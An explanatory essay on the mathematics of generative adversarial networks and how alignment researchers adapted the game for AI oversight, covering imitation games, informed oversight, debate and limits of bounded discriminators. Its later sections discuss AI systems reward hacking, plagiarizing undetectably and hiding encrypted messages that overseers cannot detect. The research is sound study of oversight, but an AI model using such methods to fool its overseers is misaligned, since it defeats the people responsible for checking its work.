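# The generative adversarial network game as a model for overseeing AI

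## The game and what the 2014 paper proved

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method that trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces samples, such as images of faces. The discriminator receives a mix of generated samples and real ones from a dataset, and outputs the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to classify samples more accurately and the generator to make the discriminator err. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). Belgrave, Fan and colleagues named the paper one of two from the 2014 NeurIPS conference that had most shaped the field since, in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (2024).

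From 2015, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, used the game as a model for supervision. In their version, the discriminator becomes an overseer, which scores a system's behaviour and improves as the system gets better at fooling it. How much of the mathematics of GANs applies to this version depends on what the 2014 paper proved and what it had to assume.

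Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Each side's progress forces the other to improve, until nobody can tell the counterfeits from genuine notes. The comparison is good, except that the generator never sees real examples. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2016) pointed out that the generator learns about the data only through the discriminator. He called this a strange kind of reinforcement learning (training by reward), in which the reward function keeps changing because the discriminator is learning too. He also suggested that the discriminator is as much a teacher as an adversary, since it passes on to the generator everything it has learned about where the samples go wrong.

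### The value function and the training loop

The generator G takes random noise z, drawn from a simple distribution p_z, and turns it into a sample G(z). The samples it makes follow some distribution p_g, while the real data follow p_data. The discriminator D takes a sample x and returns D(x), a number between 0 and 1. The two play a minimax game, meaning that one player minimizes the quantity that the other maximizes:

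min over G, max over D, of V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, taken over real samples x in the first term and over noise z in the second. The first term measures how confidently the discriminator recognizes real samples. It is at most zero, which it reaches only if D outputs 1 on all of them. The second term does the same for generated samples, where the right output is 0. The discriminator's training raises the sum of the two terms. The generator can't affect the first term, so its training lowers the second. A discriminator that always outputs 1/2 scores log ½ + log ½, which is −log 4, or about −1.386 using natural logarithms. The discriminator can therefore score at least that much whatever the generator does.

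In principle one would find the best discriminator for the current generator, improve the generator a little, and start again. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this as too expensive, and as a recipe for overfitting on a finite dataset. Their algorithm alternates instead:

1. Draw a small batch of noise and a small batch of real data, and move the discriminator's parameters one step in the direction that raises V. Do this k times.
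2. Draw a fresh batch of noise and move the generator's parameters one step in the direction that lowers V.
3. Repeat.

"Generative Adversarial Nets" used k = 1, meaning one discriminator update per generator update, which requires the least computation. The hope is that the discriminator stays close to its best response as long as the generator changes slowly. In the second step, the gradient runs backwards through the discriminator and the sample into the generator. The generator's update therefore reflects the direction in which each sample should change, as well as how it scored. This requires samples that can change by tiny amounts, as pixels can, so the original method did not apply to text, which is made of discrete words.

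The game differed from earlier work mainly in using an opponent that keeps learning. Noise-contrastive estimation, an older technique, also trains a model by having it distinguish data from noise, but the source of the noise is fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that learning then slows dramatically once the model is even roughly right about a few of the variables, because the noise becomes too easy to tell from the data. In the adversarial game, the task stays hard because the generator improves during training.

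The loss in step 2 gives the generator little guidance early in training, when its samples are poor. The discriminator rejects these samples with near certainty, so D(G(z)) is close to 0. There, log(1 − D) is almost flat as a function of the raw score that the discriminator converts into a probability. If D is 0.01 on a sample, the slope has size 0.01. "Generative Adversarial Nets" proposes that the generator maximize log D(G(z)) instead, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point.

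They correctly wrote that the change leaves the game's resting point where it was, but the game is no longer zero-sum, and Goodfellow later described the new loss as heuristic. In *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, including Goodfellow, pointed out that the experiments published in 2014 used the new loss, while the theorems cover the original one. In *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020), Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues showed that the new loss changes which measure of distance between p_data and p_g the generator approximately minimizes. The new measure penalizes implausible samples heavily and missing kinds of sample only lightly, so a generator that cannot match the data exactly will tend to produce good samples with little variety.

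### The optimal discriminator and the Jensen–Shannon divergence

The theory starts by holding the generator fixed and asking for the optimal discriminator, the best possible one with no limit on computation or data. Because such a discriminator can choose its output at each point x independently, the problem splits into one small problem per point. Write a for p_data(x), b for p_g(x) and y for the output D(x). The contribution of the point to V is

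a log y + b log(1 − y)

Setting the derivative a/y − b/(1 − y) to zero gives y = a/(a + b), so that

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains this formula with a fair coin. If heads means drawing a sample from the data and tails means drawing one from the generator, D*(x) is the probability that the coin came up heads, given only the sample x. Biau, Sangnier and colleagues (2018), in *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs*, were the first to prove that no other discriminator does as well when the generator gives every possible sample some probability.

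Next, put D* back into V. The result, which the 2014 paper calls C(G), is the score that the generator faces against the best possible opponent:

C(G) = E_data[log(p_data / (p_data + p_g))] + E_g[log(p_g / (p_data + p_g))]

The subscripts show whether the average runs over real or generated samples. Let m be the even mixture of the two distributions, (p_data + p_g)/2. Both denominators equal 2m, and taking the factor of 2 out of each logarithm leaves −log 2 twice, which is −log 4. What remains is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p_data from m plus that of p_g from m. (The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.) Half the sum of these two terms is by definition the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD, and so

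C(G) = −log 4 + 2·JSD(p_data, p_g)

The JSD is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and its maximum is log 2, about 0.693, which it reaches when they have no outcome in common. This gives the paper's main theorem, that against an optimal discriminator the generator's score reaches its minimum, −log 4, only when the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly.

For example, suppose the data produce two outcomes, A and B, equally often, while the generator produces A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The optimal discriminator outputs 0.5/1.4, or about 0.357, on A, and 0.5/0.6, or about 0.833, on B. An A is probably fake because the generator produces too many of them. C(G) is about −1.183, compared with a minimum of about −1.386. Half the difference is the JSD, about 0.102 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The table repeats this calculation as the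 generator improves. It also shows how often the optimal discriminator would correctly guess a sample's source if half the samples came from the data and half from the generator.

| Generator's probabilities (A, B) | D* on A | D* on B | C(G) | JSD | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.357 | 0.833 | −1.183 | 0.102 | 70% |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.417 | 0.625 | −1.344 | 0.021 | 60% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.386 | 0 | 50% |

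The last row is the equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. When p_g equals p_data, the formula for D* gives 1/2 everywhere, and no discriminator can do better. The generator cannot gain either, because every sample earns the same score when D is 1/2 everywhere. But this also means the generator would lose nothing by moving away from p_data, so only the discriminator's ability to respond keeps it there.

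### What the proof assumes

The theorem locates the best outcome without showing that training gets there. For that the paper has a second result, which says that p_g converges to p_data. The argument is short. For any fixed discriminator, V is a linear function of p_g. The maximum of a family of linear functions is convex, or bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms to get stuck in. Small enough downhill steps therefore lead to the one true minimum. The argument needs three things:

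- Both models have unlimited capacity. The generator must be able to represent the data distribution and the discriminator must be able to represent D*. Biau and colleagues call an exact match between generator and data "a very special case", one that complex data such as photographs do not satisfy.
- The discriminator reaches its optimum before every update of the generator. The actual algorithm gives it one gradient step.
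- Each update changes the distribution p_g directly, as if one could raise the probability of a particular image and leave the rest alone. Real training changes the weights of a network, and every weight affects many images at once.

The third gap is the one that breaks the proof. V is bowl-shaped as a function of p_g, but generally not as a function of the generator's weights. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that when both players are neural networks, the game is nonconvex for one and nonconcave for the other, and the classical conditions for convergence fail. In the first version of their paper, from June 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote only that using a neural network introduces multiple critical points. In the published conference version, they wrote more directly that they optimize the network's parameters rather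 than p_g itself, "so the proofs do not apply."

The formula for D* also relies on a smaller condition, which *Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes* (2026) states explicitly, that both distributions must give positive density to every point. Goodfellow's tutorial explains that the discriminator is never trained at points where neither the data nor the generator ever puts a sample, so its output there is undefined. D* is therefore defined only for the kinds of sample that have already appeared.

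The case for GANs in 2014 therefore rested on modest experiments with handwritten digits, faces and small colour photographs. On an estimate of how well the generator accounts for unseen data, GANs scored 225 on the digits, against 214 for the best earlier model in the comparison, and 2057 on the faces, against 2110. Goodfellow and his co-authors warned that this estimate is noisy and works badly for high-dimensional data such as images, and they claimed only that their samples were competitive with those of the better existing models. They also noted that recent work, some of it co-written by Goodfellow, had found adversarial examples, which are inputs with imperceptible changes that make a network misclassify them with confidence. If a network can confidently recognize a class in an image with none of the features a person would look for, a generator might satisfy its discriminator in the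 same way. They concluded only that GAN training "could be inefficient".

Later work also narrowed what the Jensen–Shannon result can explain. Fedus and colleagues argued that the divergence describes the end of training and need not shrink at each step. In one of their tests, the data lay along a line and the generator started on a parallel line. Because the lines didn't touch, the divergence was stuck at its maximum and didn't show which way to move the generator, yet a GAN with the replacement loss still reached the data. Training can therefore succeed even when the proof's assumptions fail, and whether it does has to be settled by experiment and other theory.

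"Generative Adversarial Nets" describes one way training can fail, which it calls "the Helvetica scenario". If the generator trains for too long without an update to the discriminator, it may map too many values of the noise z to the same sample and lose the variety of the data. This is now usually called mode collapse, meaning that the generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample found in the data. Goodfellow wrote in 2016 that complete collapse is rare but that partial collapse, such as producing many pictures of the same dog from different angles, is common.

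In the two-outcome example, if the discriminator is frozen at its outputs of 0.357 on A and 0.833 on B, the generator's best strategy is to produce B every time, because B always scores higher, even though half the data are As. The score of a single sample does not reflect how often the generator has already made that sample. Only another update to the discriminator, which would now give B a lower score, corrects the error.

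### Two features that matter for oversight

No person has to label the discriminator's training data. The training program labels each batch 1 if it came from the dataset and 0 if it came from the generator, and these labels stay correct however good the generator becomes. But a label records where a sample came from, which indicates whether the sample is good only if all the real samples are examples of what we want. An overseer that has to judge an AI system's actions needs labels for whether those actions were good, and somebody has to supply them.

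The other feature is the equilibrium. Against a perfect generator, even the optimal discriminator outputs 1/2 for every sample, and in Zhao's words "no observation carries information about which source generated the sample." This is success for someone who wants realistic images, but it is also the point at which the training signal runs out. Google's *GAN Training*, a page from its course for developers, warns that a generator that keeps training against a discriminator that can only guess at random is learning from "junk feedback", and that its quality may then collapse.

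## How alignment researchers used the game, and their own objections

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at UC Berkeley, made one of the first detailed attempts to turn the GAN game into a way of supervising AI. He proposed it in a 2015 post, which Arbital copied as *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. He wanted a compromise between two kinds of training. In the first, a person rates the system's actions and the system learns to earn high ratings, which is reasonable while the system is too weak to fool the person. In the second, imitation learning, the system learns to behave like a human demonstrator, which is reasonable once it is capable enough to copy one. Christiano expected real systems to have uneven abilities, so a system might be able to manipulate its users before it could imitate them.

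### Meeting the machine halfway

In the proposal, a human called Hugh takes the place of the real data, and two AI systems, Arthur and Eva, are the generator and the discriminator. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, such as writing an explanatory document of a certain quality, and Eva guesses whose attempt is whose. Arthur knows nothing about the task and only tries to pass for Hugh. Unlike the real data in a GAN, Hugh also adapts. He tries to pass for Arthur, but he must always complete the task.

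A companion post, Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, shows why Hugh should avoid behavior that Arthur cannot learn. Suppose Hugh sometimes collects a star in a video game, and Arthur, the AI player, cannot learn to do the same. Eva may learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human. Arthur then chases stars and scores very few points, even if it could have matched Hugh's score by other means. Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to work out Eva's rule and stop collecting stars, so that Eva has to find some other difference.

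Christiano later gave a similar example with a tower of blocks. An expert stacks the blocks quickly, and the tower stands 99% of the time. A clumsier agent that stacks at the same speed knocks it over every time. The agent ought to stack slowly, but the expert never does, so an agent trained to imitate the expert is more likely to stack fast and fail, which at least resembles the 1% of cases where the expert's tower falls. The expert could help by slowing down, but finding a method within the agent's abilities may be much harder than doing the task, because the expert has to understand those abilities in detail. Christiano wrote that it was not at all clear whether having the expert adapt to the agent in this way could work.

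The game can teach only what the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur, as Christiano called it, can do. The intersection can accomplish a task if Hugh and Arthur can each accomplish it in a way that Eva can't tell apart from the other's. This is stricter than requiring that both can do the task. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can move, but their intersection cannot.

The argument for this limit assumes that Eva can learn to tell success from failure. Suppose Arthur never learns the task. Hugh always completes it, so Eva can tell the two apart. Eva's classifier then divides the successful methods into those it attributes to Hugh, none of which Arthur can find, and those it attributes to Arthur, none of which Hugh can find. Training therefore fails only when Eva can divide the methods this way. The argument depends mostly on the assumption about Eva, because if Eva mistakes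 some failures for successes, Arthur can pass for Hugh while failing.

Christiano thought the scheme was relatively safe because nobody in it optimizes for effects on the world. Arthur optimizes only for Eva's guesses, and Hugh does all the planning about how to achieve the task. If Eva can recognize a catastrophe, causing one would also reveal to her that Arthur was acting, since Hugh would be very unlikely to cause one. However, Hugh has to understand Eva's model well enough to know what looks like AI. In Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano called this a novel kind of transparency and said it was hard to know how difficult it would be without trying. Arthur also cannot outperform its demonstrator, although Christiano hoped to raise that limit by giving Hugh AI assistants trained in the same way.

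He also noted that experiments with GANs had already shown that Eva and Arthur need to be roughly evenly matched. A discriminator that is too strong gives the generator little guidance, as with the 2014 paper's original loss, and one that is too weak fails to penalize its faults.

Evenly matched players can still fail to make progress. If Eva trains only against Arthur's latest strategy, the two may cycle through the same strategies indefinitely, with Eva losing every time. To prevent this, Christiano proposed training Eva against all of Arthur's strategies so far, weighted equally, and rewarding it for being unpredictable. The idea of training against all past strategies comes from a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, who trained a classifier to distinguish an expert from all of the learner's previous strategies, then trained the learner to fool it. They assumed that the learner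 could do as well as the expert on any score the classifier might produce, whereas Christiano was most interested in the case where the learner could not.

### A reward function that searches for its own mistakes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) borrowed the game to deal with reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way the score's designer did not intend. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so shuts off its vision. A learned reward function can be exploited in the same way, because it may give far too high a value to some unusual kind of input, and the system has an incentive to find that input.

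Amodei and colleagues, who included Christiano, pointed out that the system and its reward function are in effect adversaries, but only the system can act. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, which would explore the environment for scenarios that the system rates as high reward but a human labels as low. They called this "reminiscent of generative adversarial networks". The idea takes up one paragraph in a list of ten preliminary approaches, with no algorithm or experiment.

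The new proposal resembles a GAN much less closely than Christiano's game does. It needs a person to judge each scenario, whereas a GAN gets its labels automatically. The person's judgment takes time and may be wrong.

The reward agent also has a more active job than a discriminator, which only classifies the samples the generator produces. This is an improvement in one respect, because a checker that searches for kinds of sample that have never appeared could find an error in the reward function before the system exploits it, whereas a discriminator learns nothing about such samples.

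The biggest difference is that there is no dataset of correct behaviour for the system to match, so the 2014 theorem that the generator does best by reproducing the data exactly does not apply. The system might stop losing to the reward agent because it behaves well, or because it has found bad behaviour that the reward agent never brings to a human or that the human fails to recognize.

Amodei and colleagues added that the reward agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the system it checks, but they did not explain the phrase. Christiano's work on a related problem shows that it can't just mean more intelligent.

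### Informed oversight

That problem is informed oversight, which means making an overseer know what the agent knows about the quality of its own action. Christiano described it in March 2016, in a post that does not mention GANs. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes it using a weak agent A and a stronger overseer B. A produces an action y, whose true value to B is U(y), and B gives it a reward B(y). If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning roughly that A knows nothing that would improve the estimate, then A does best by trying to produce good actions. But A may have had thoughts while choosing y that B never has, even though B is smarter overall.

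*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, illustrated this with plagiarism. Suppose we train a system to write original novels and a human scores the results. The system needs only one existing book to plagiarize. Even a human much cleverer than the system may not know which book it copied, and would have to compare its novel with every existing book to be sure that it copied none. The system could also reword its source enough to defeat a text search, even if anyone who saw the two books side by side would recognize the copy.

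Christiano made the connection with GANs in later work on designing rewards. He said GANs were probably the most plausible existing way to train a system to imitate a human, but showed that they too fail against plagiarism. If a human draws original pictures and the agent alters existing ones, the discriminator would have to do the same impossible search as the human reader, so the agent may get as much reward for copying as for drawing.

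An overseer that scores the agent's work can check for copying by looking at how the agent produced it. If the agent was looking at a particular painting while it drew, we can tell the overseer which one. But a GAN's discriminator has to work out whether a picture came from the agent or the human without being told. If only the agent's picture comes with a record of a neural network's computations, the discriminator can answer correctly every time without looking at either picture. The agent would then get the same low score for an original drawing as for a copy, and would learn nothing.

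This objection applies only to games about origin. When the question is whether the work is good, the overseer can know whose it is, and seeing the agent's internal state helps. The reward agent in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could therefore inspect the system it checks, while Eva cannot inspect Arthur. But only the game about origin provides correct labels automatically, so anyone who adapts the GAN for oversight has to give up either those labels or access to the agent's internal state. That access is also less useful if nobody can interpret the internal state. Christiano pointed out that an agent may have memorized a picture in its weights and could then copy it without looking at the original.

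In the MIRI agenda, Taylor and colleagues also considered a system that answers questions in the style of a particular human, with a discriminator that tries to tell its answers from the human's. They warned that if the discriminator can judge grammar but not content, the system will learn to give grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct. A better discriminator would reduce this problem. Later theory describes more exactly what a limited discriminator can miss.

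The other warning is that a picture generator could hide encrypted messages in its pictures, which would look like random noise to anyone without the key. Without the key, no overseer of any practical strength could tell these pictures from innocent ones. Taylor and colleagues considered this less plausible than plagiarism but thought it showed the difficulty especially clearly. I think plagiarism is more useful for judging the GAN comparison, because the evidence the overseer lacks does exist in that case, and the overseer could in principle be led to it.

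Christiano continued to work on this gap in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which considers a model that predicts what cameras will show after a sequence of actions. Some sequences tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may have information about the tampering that a person who sees only the predicted footage lacks.

### Reports and variety

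One reply is to make the agent supply the missing evidence. Taylor and colleagues credit Christiano with suggesting that a system output a report with each action to help the overseer evaluate it. A system that writes a novel, for example, might list the books it borrowed from. Training would reward the system for an informative report, even when the information lowers the novel's score. Taylor and colleagues did not know what form such reports should take in general, since a format designed to reveal plagiarism might not cover an offence nobody had thought of.

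Reports work best when the agent wants to give them. For example, if the agent fills in part of a Sudoku puzzle, the overseer may be unable to tell whether this part belongs to a complete solution, but an agent that has the complete solution can show it. A plagiarist has an incentive to withhold the report. A comment on Arbital's page therefore restates the problem as how to elicit the arguments against an action.

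Rewarding those arguments creates another problem. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders considered an agent that maximizes the sum of the overseer's evaluation and a measure of how informative its explanation is. When a good explanation would lower the evaluation, this sum affects both which action the agent takes and how honestly it explains that action. According to the Arbital comment, one result is that the agent picks actions because there is a lot to say about them.

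The forum post *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* tries to do without reports. An agent often has many strategies that look good to the overseer, and it may settle on a bad one. The post proposes an extra reward for entropy, a measure of how varied the agent's outputs are, so that the agent has to produce the whole range of good-looking solutions. A commenter replied that measuring this variety would probably take a second learned model, which couldn't tell good actions from bad ones either, for the same reason that oversight was hard to begin with. Bad solutions may also be more varied than good ones, because there may be only a few ways for a plan to work and many ways for it to contain a subtle error.

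### Scoring an imitator without a discriminator

Jessica Taylor, the MIRI agenda's first author, compared GANs with an alternative called "retrodiction" in Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*. In retrodiction, the imitator outputs a probability distribution over possible answers instead of submitting an answer for a discriminator to judge. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's actual answer.

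This removes the incentive to hide messages without anyone having to detect them. Suppose an imitator of human-made pictures shifts half its probability to pictures with hidden messages, which the human never makes. Every picture the human does make then has half its previous probability, so the imitator's score on each one drops by log 2, or about 0.69.

Retrodiction has two weaknesses that GANs do not share. The first is that a system may be able to produce human-like answers efficiently without being able to calculate how likely it was to give a particular answer. Taylor and colleagues noted that variational autoencoders, a practical retrodiction method, can imitate a human efficiently only with "reversible" algorithms, whereas a GAN's generator can in principle use any algorithm.

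Judging an imitator's absolute quality from its retrodiction score is also hard, because a low score might mean either that the imitator is poor or that the human is unpredictable. The GAN has the advantage when a fault is easy to check. For example, if humans always solve their Sudoku puzzles, the discriminator can check the imitator's solution and reject it if it is invalid. Retrodiction has the advantage when a fault is impossible to detect.

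Researchers still disagree about whether imitation itself is safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six published arguments, including one by Christiano from 2016, that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. They discuss supervised learning, which does not need a discriminator, so even if they are right, the problems of adversarial training remain.

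### Raising the penalty when detection is unlikely

In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders accepted that the overseer will usually miss a forbidden action and proposed compensating by making the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. Saunders took the principle from Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain.

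Suppose an agent writes reports using a library of 10,000 books, and the overseer compares each report with ten books chosen at random. If the agent has copied from one book, the chance of catching it is 1 in 1,000. An undetected copy earns a reward of 1, and doing nothing earns 0. With a fixed penalty of 2, copying earns 0.997 on average, so the penalty has almost no effect. If the penalty of 2 is divided by the chance of detection, it becomes 2,000. Copying then earns about −1 on average, and the agent does better by doing nothing.

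The difficulty is learning this average. In the forum discussion of the proposal, *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, a commenter noted that the number of training examples needed is roughly the variance of the reward divided by the square of the tolerated error. The table applies this formula to the library example, with a tolerated error of 0.5.

| Chance of detection | Penalty | Average reward for copying | Examples needed |
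|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20 | −1.1 | about 160 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | −1.0 | about 16,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2 billion | −1.0 | about 16 billion |

In the last row, the penalty would probably never occur during training, so training would produce the same agent as it would with no penalty. Saunders replied that a sufficiently intelligent agent could work out the expected penalty without experiencing it. The commenter objected that a reinforcement learning agent acquires its goals only through training, so very large punishments have to occur during training at some point. I find the objection convincing for agents that learn only from the rewards they receive, because Saunders's reply works only for an agent that already cares about rewards it has only calculated.

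Saunders also conceded that an agent unsure of what is forbidden would respond badly to the scheme. It might write about an obscure blog post even when an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable, because so many books discuss Shakespeare that it could easily repeat one by accident. Worse, it would prefer actions whose faults, if any, would be hardest to detect.

Saunders suggested that a more intelligent overseer could improve the odds of detection by monitoring which books the agent consults or reading parts of its memory. An adversarial model that grows more intelligent along with the agent could do the same job. As in a GAN, the agent would face an improving opponent, but the game would be about quality and the opponent could look inside the agent. The commenter answered that the overseer would then have to understand the agent's internals, as in Christiano's original approach, though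 a 1 in 1,000 chance of detecting plagiarism should be somewhat easier to achieve than a 90% chance.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a different contest, in which two equally strong agents argue against each other and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Since the judge does not have to guess where an argument came from, each agent can see the other's internal activations. Irving and colleagues expected this to make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not always easy to refute.

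## Theory: limited discriminators, unstable training and mode collapse

The 2014 theorem describes a generator facing an ideal discriminator. With ordinary networks, a generator might not resemble the data even when its discriminator can only guess, and training might never get that far. Similarly, an overseer that finds no fault in a system may have missed something, and even finding every fault may not be enough to train the system successfully.

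### What a small discriminator can miss

Arora, Ge and colleagues showed in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) that winning the game guarantees much less than the ideal theorem suggests. A generator can keep the average scores that a discriminator with p parameters gives to real and generated samples within ε of each other using only about p/ε² distinct outputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, that is about 100 million outputs, while the real data may have endless variety.

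The generator in the proof repeats a list of real samples. For any one discriminator, the average score on a long random list is close to the average on all the data, just as a poll of 1,000 voters comes close to the result for the whole electorate. The chance of a large gap between the two averages shrinks exponentially as the list grows. A discriminator with p parameters can take only a limited number of meaningfully different forms, so a list somewhat longer than p/ε² is unlikely to produce a large gap for any of them. More real data doesn't help the discriminator, because the limit comes from its size.

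A GAN with a limited discriminator therefore minimizes what Arora and colleagues call the neural net distance, rather than the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). The neural net distance is the largest gap in average score that any network of the given size can produce. It can be close to zero between a continuous distribution and a finite list of samples from it, even though the JSD between them is always at its maximum, log 2.

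*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) tests whether real GANs have this fault. The test uses the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. In general, duplicates become likely once a sample reaches about the square root of the number of possibilities. Arora and Zhang drew a batch of images from a generator, had a program flag the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye for duplicates. If batches of size s often contain a duplicate, the generator has roughly s² distinct outputs.

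When a standard GAN trained on over 200,000 photographs of celebrities generated faces in batches of about 400, at least half of the batches contained duplicates. This suggests that it could produce about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set contained. The nearest training photographs looked different from the duplicates, so the generator had not just memorized photographs. ALI, a different design, needed batches of about 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which suggests about a million distinct faces. When Arora and Zhang enlarged only the discriminator, diversity grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, roughly as the theory predicts.

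The test can underestimate how many different images a generator can produce. A generator that produces one image 10% of the time, which would also be a fault, will probably repeat it within 20 samples, even if it can produce millions of others.

A better choice of discriminator can avoid the problem in some cases. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) constructs discriminators of bounded size for particular families of generator, such as invertible neural networks, and proves that they detect missing variety. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) explains that the set of possible discriminators must be rich enough to separate different distributions, yet small enough that results on a finite sample hold for the whole distribution. But to use this approach for oversight, the designer must know in advance what family of behaviours the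 system can produce.

### Generators that fool every efficient discriminator

A large enough discriminator would beat the generator that repeats a list. However, *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives strong evidence that a discriminator much larger than its generator is not always good enough.

The argument uses pseudorandom generators, functions from cryptography that stretch a short string of random bits into a longer one that no efficient program can tell from true randomness. A generator that turns 100 bits into 1,000 can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^1000 possible strings. It misses almost all of them, yet no efficient test can detect this.

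Chen and colleagues assume that *local* pseudorandom generators exist, in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits, however long the input is. Nobody had proved this, but cryptographers widely believed it, and several broad families of attack provably fail against the leading candidate. Locality lets a small, shallow neural network compute the generator.

Under this assumption, the theorem has the following scope:

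- The target can be any "diverse" distribution that a network of fixed depth and polynomial size can produce. "Diverse" means that no list of 2^m points comes close to it, where m is the number of random inputs to the generator. (Polynomial size means that the network grows no faster than some fixed power of m.)
- The generator also has fixed depth and polynomial size.
- The discriminators include every network of the common ReLU type with polynomial size and depth, provided that small changes in the input do not change the output too sharply.

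For every such target, there is a generator that fools all of these discriminators. The gap between a discriminator's average score on the generator's outputs and on the target shrinks faster than any inverse power of m. Yet the outputs stay a fixed Wasserstein distance from the target, which is how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. This result holds even with unlimited data, and even when another generator could match the target perfectly.

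Chen and colleagues built these generators by hand, and their theorem doesn't imply that training would find one. They also showed that success is hard to certify, because an unconditional proof that an explicit generator fools even quite small discriminators, while stretching its input only modestly, would imply lower bounds on circuit size that complexity theorists had sought for decades.

An overseer with limited computation therefore can't conclude that an imitator matches a human from seeing no difference in their outputs. Making the overseer far larger doesn't fix this, so size alone can't provide the more powerful checker that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls for. An overseer that could see the random seed behind each output would detect the difference immediately, but such access ruins a game in which the overseer has to judge whether an output came from the human or the imitator.

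The theorem is also somewhat reassuring. If one of these discriminators could test how often a program crashes, the imitator's programs must crash at almost the same rate as the human's, because otherwise the test would tell them apart. The remaining danger is in properties of the output that no efficient test can detect, such as whether it contains the encrypted messages that MIRI's researchers worried about.

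### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

Even very simple games can defeat gradient training. Suppose one player chooses a number x to lower V = xy, and the other chooses y to raise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can change V alone. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same time, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx. The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

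(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Every step therefore moves the players further away. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and after 100 steps the distance is about 1.64 times what it was at the start. The players spiral outwards, completing a turn about every 63 steps. Smaller steps make the spiral tighter, but it still goes outwards. With η = 0.01, each turn adds about 3% to the distance.

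Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same behaviour in a very small GAN. Every real data point is 0, the generator outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator multiplies its input by a slope ψ. While θ is away from 0, the slope grows steeper and pushes θ towards 0. But the slope is steepest when θ reaches 0, so θ overshoots and the process repeats on the other side. Alternating updates, as in the 2014 algorithm, stop the outward spiral, but the players then circle the equilibrium indefinitely.

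A GAN game always has an equilibrium if the generator can reproduce the data exactly, but Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) proved in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that it may have none otherwise. In their example, the data follow a bell curve, and the generator can shift its own bell curve but cannot make it as wide. The generator's best match is a narrower curve with the same centre. The optimal discriminator then rates samples far from the centre as more likely to be real, so the generator gains by shifting its curve to one side. The discriminator changes its strategy in response, and no pair of strategies is stable. Other games with an imperfect generator do have equilibria, including some in which the generator's curve is too wide.

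Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested three standard GAN designs. They trained each on handwritten digits and on faces for 200,000 generator updates, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more. If the GANs had reached an equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its score, but in all six cases the score improved rapidly while the images lost all their quality. The good images had depended on the discriminator continuing to train. This is a warning against training an overseer once and then optimizing a system against the frozen copy.

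A discriminator can also be too good to train the generator. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Arjovsky and Bottou observed that realistic images fill only a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values. A generator with fewer random inputs than pixels also produces a thin surface. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over any substantial area, much as two curves drawn on paper usually cross only at points. A discriminator can then separate real from generated images perfectly, but its output is flat almost everywhere on both surfaces, so it gives the generator no direction for improvement. The JSD is log 2 however close the surfaces are.

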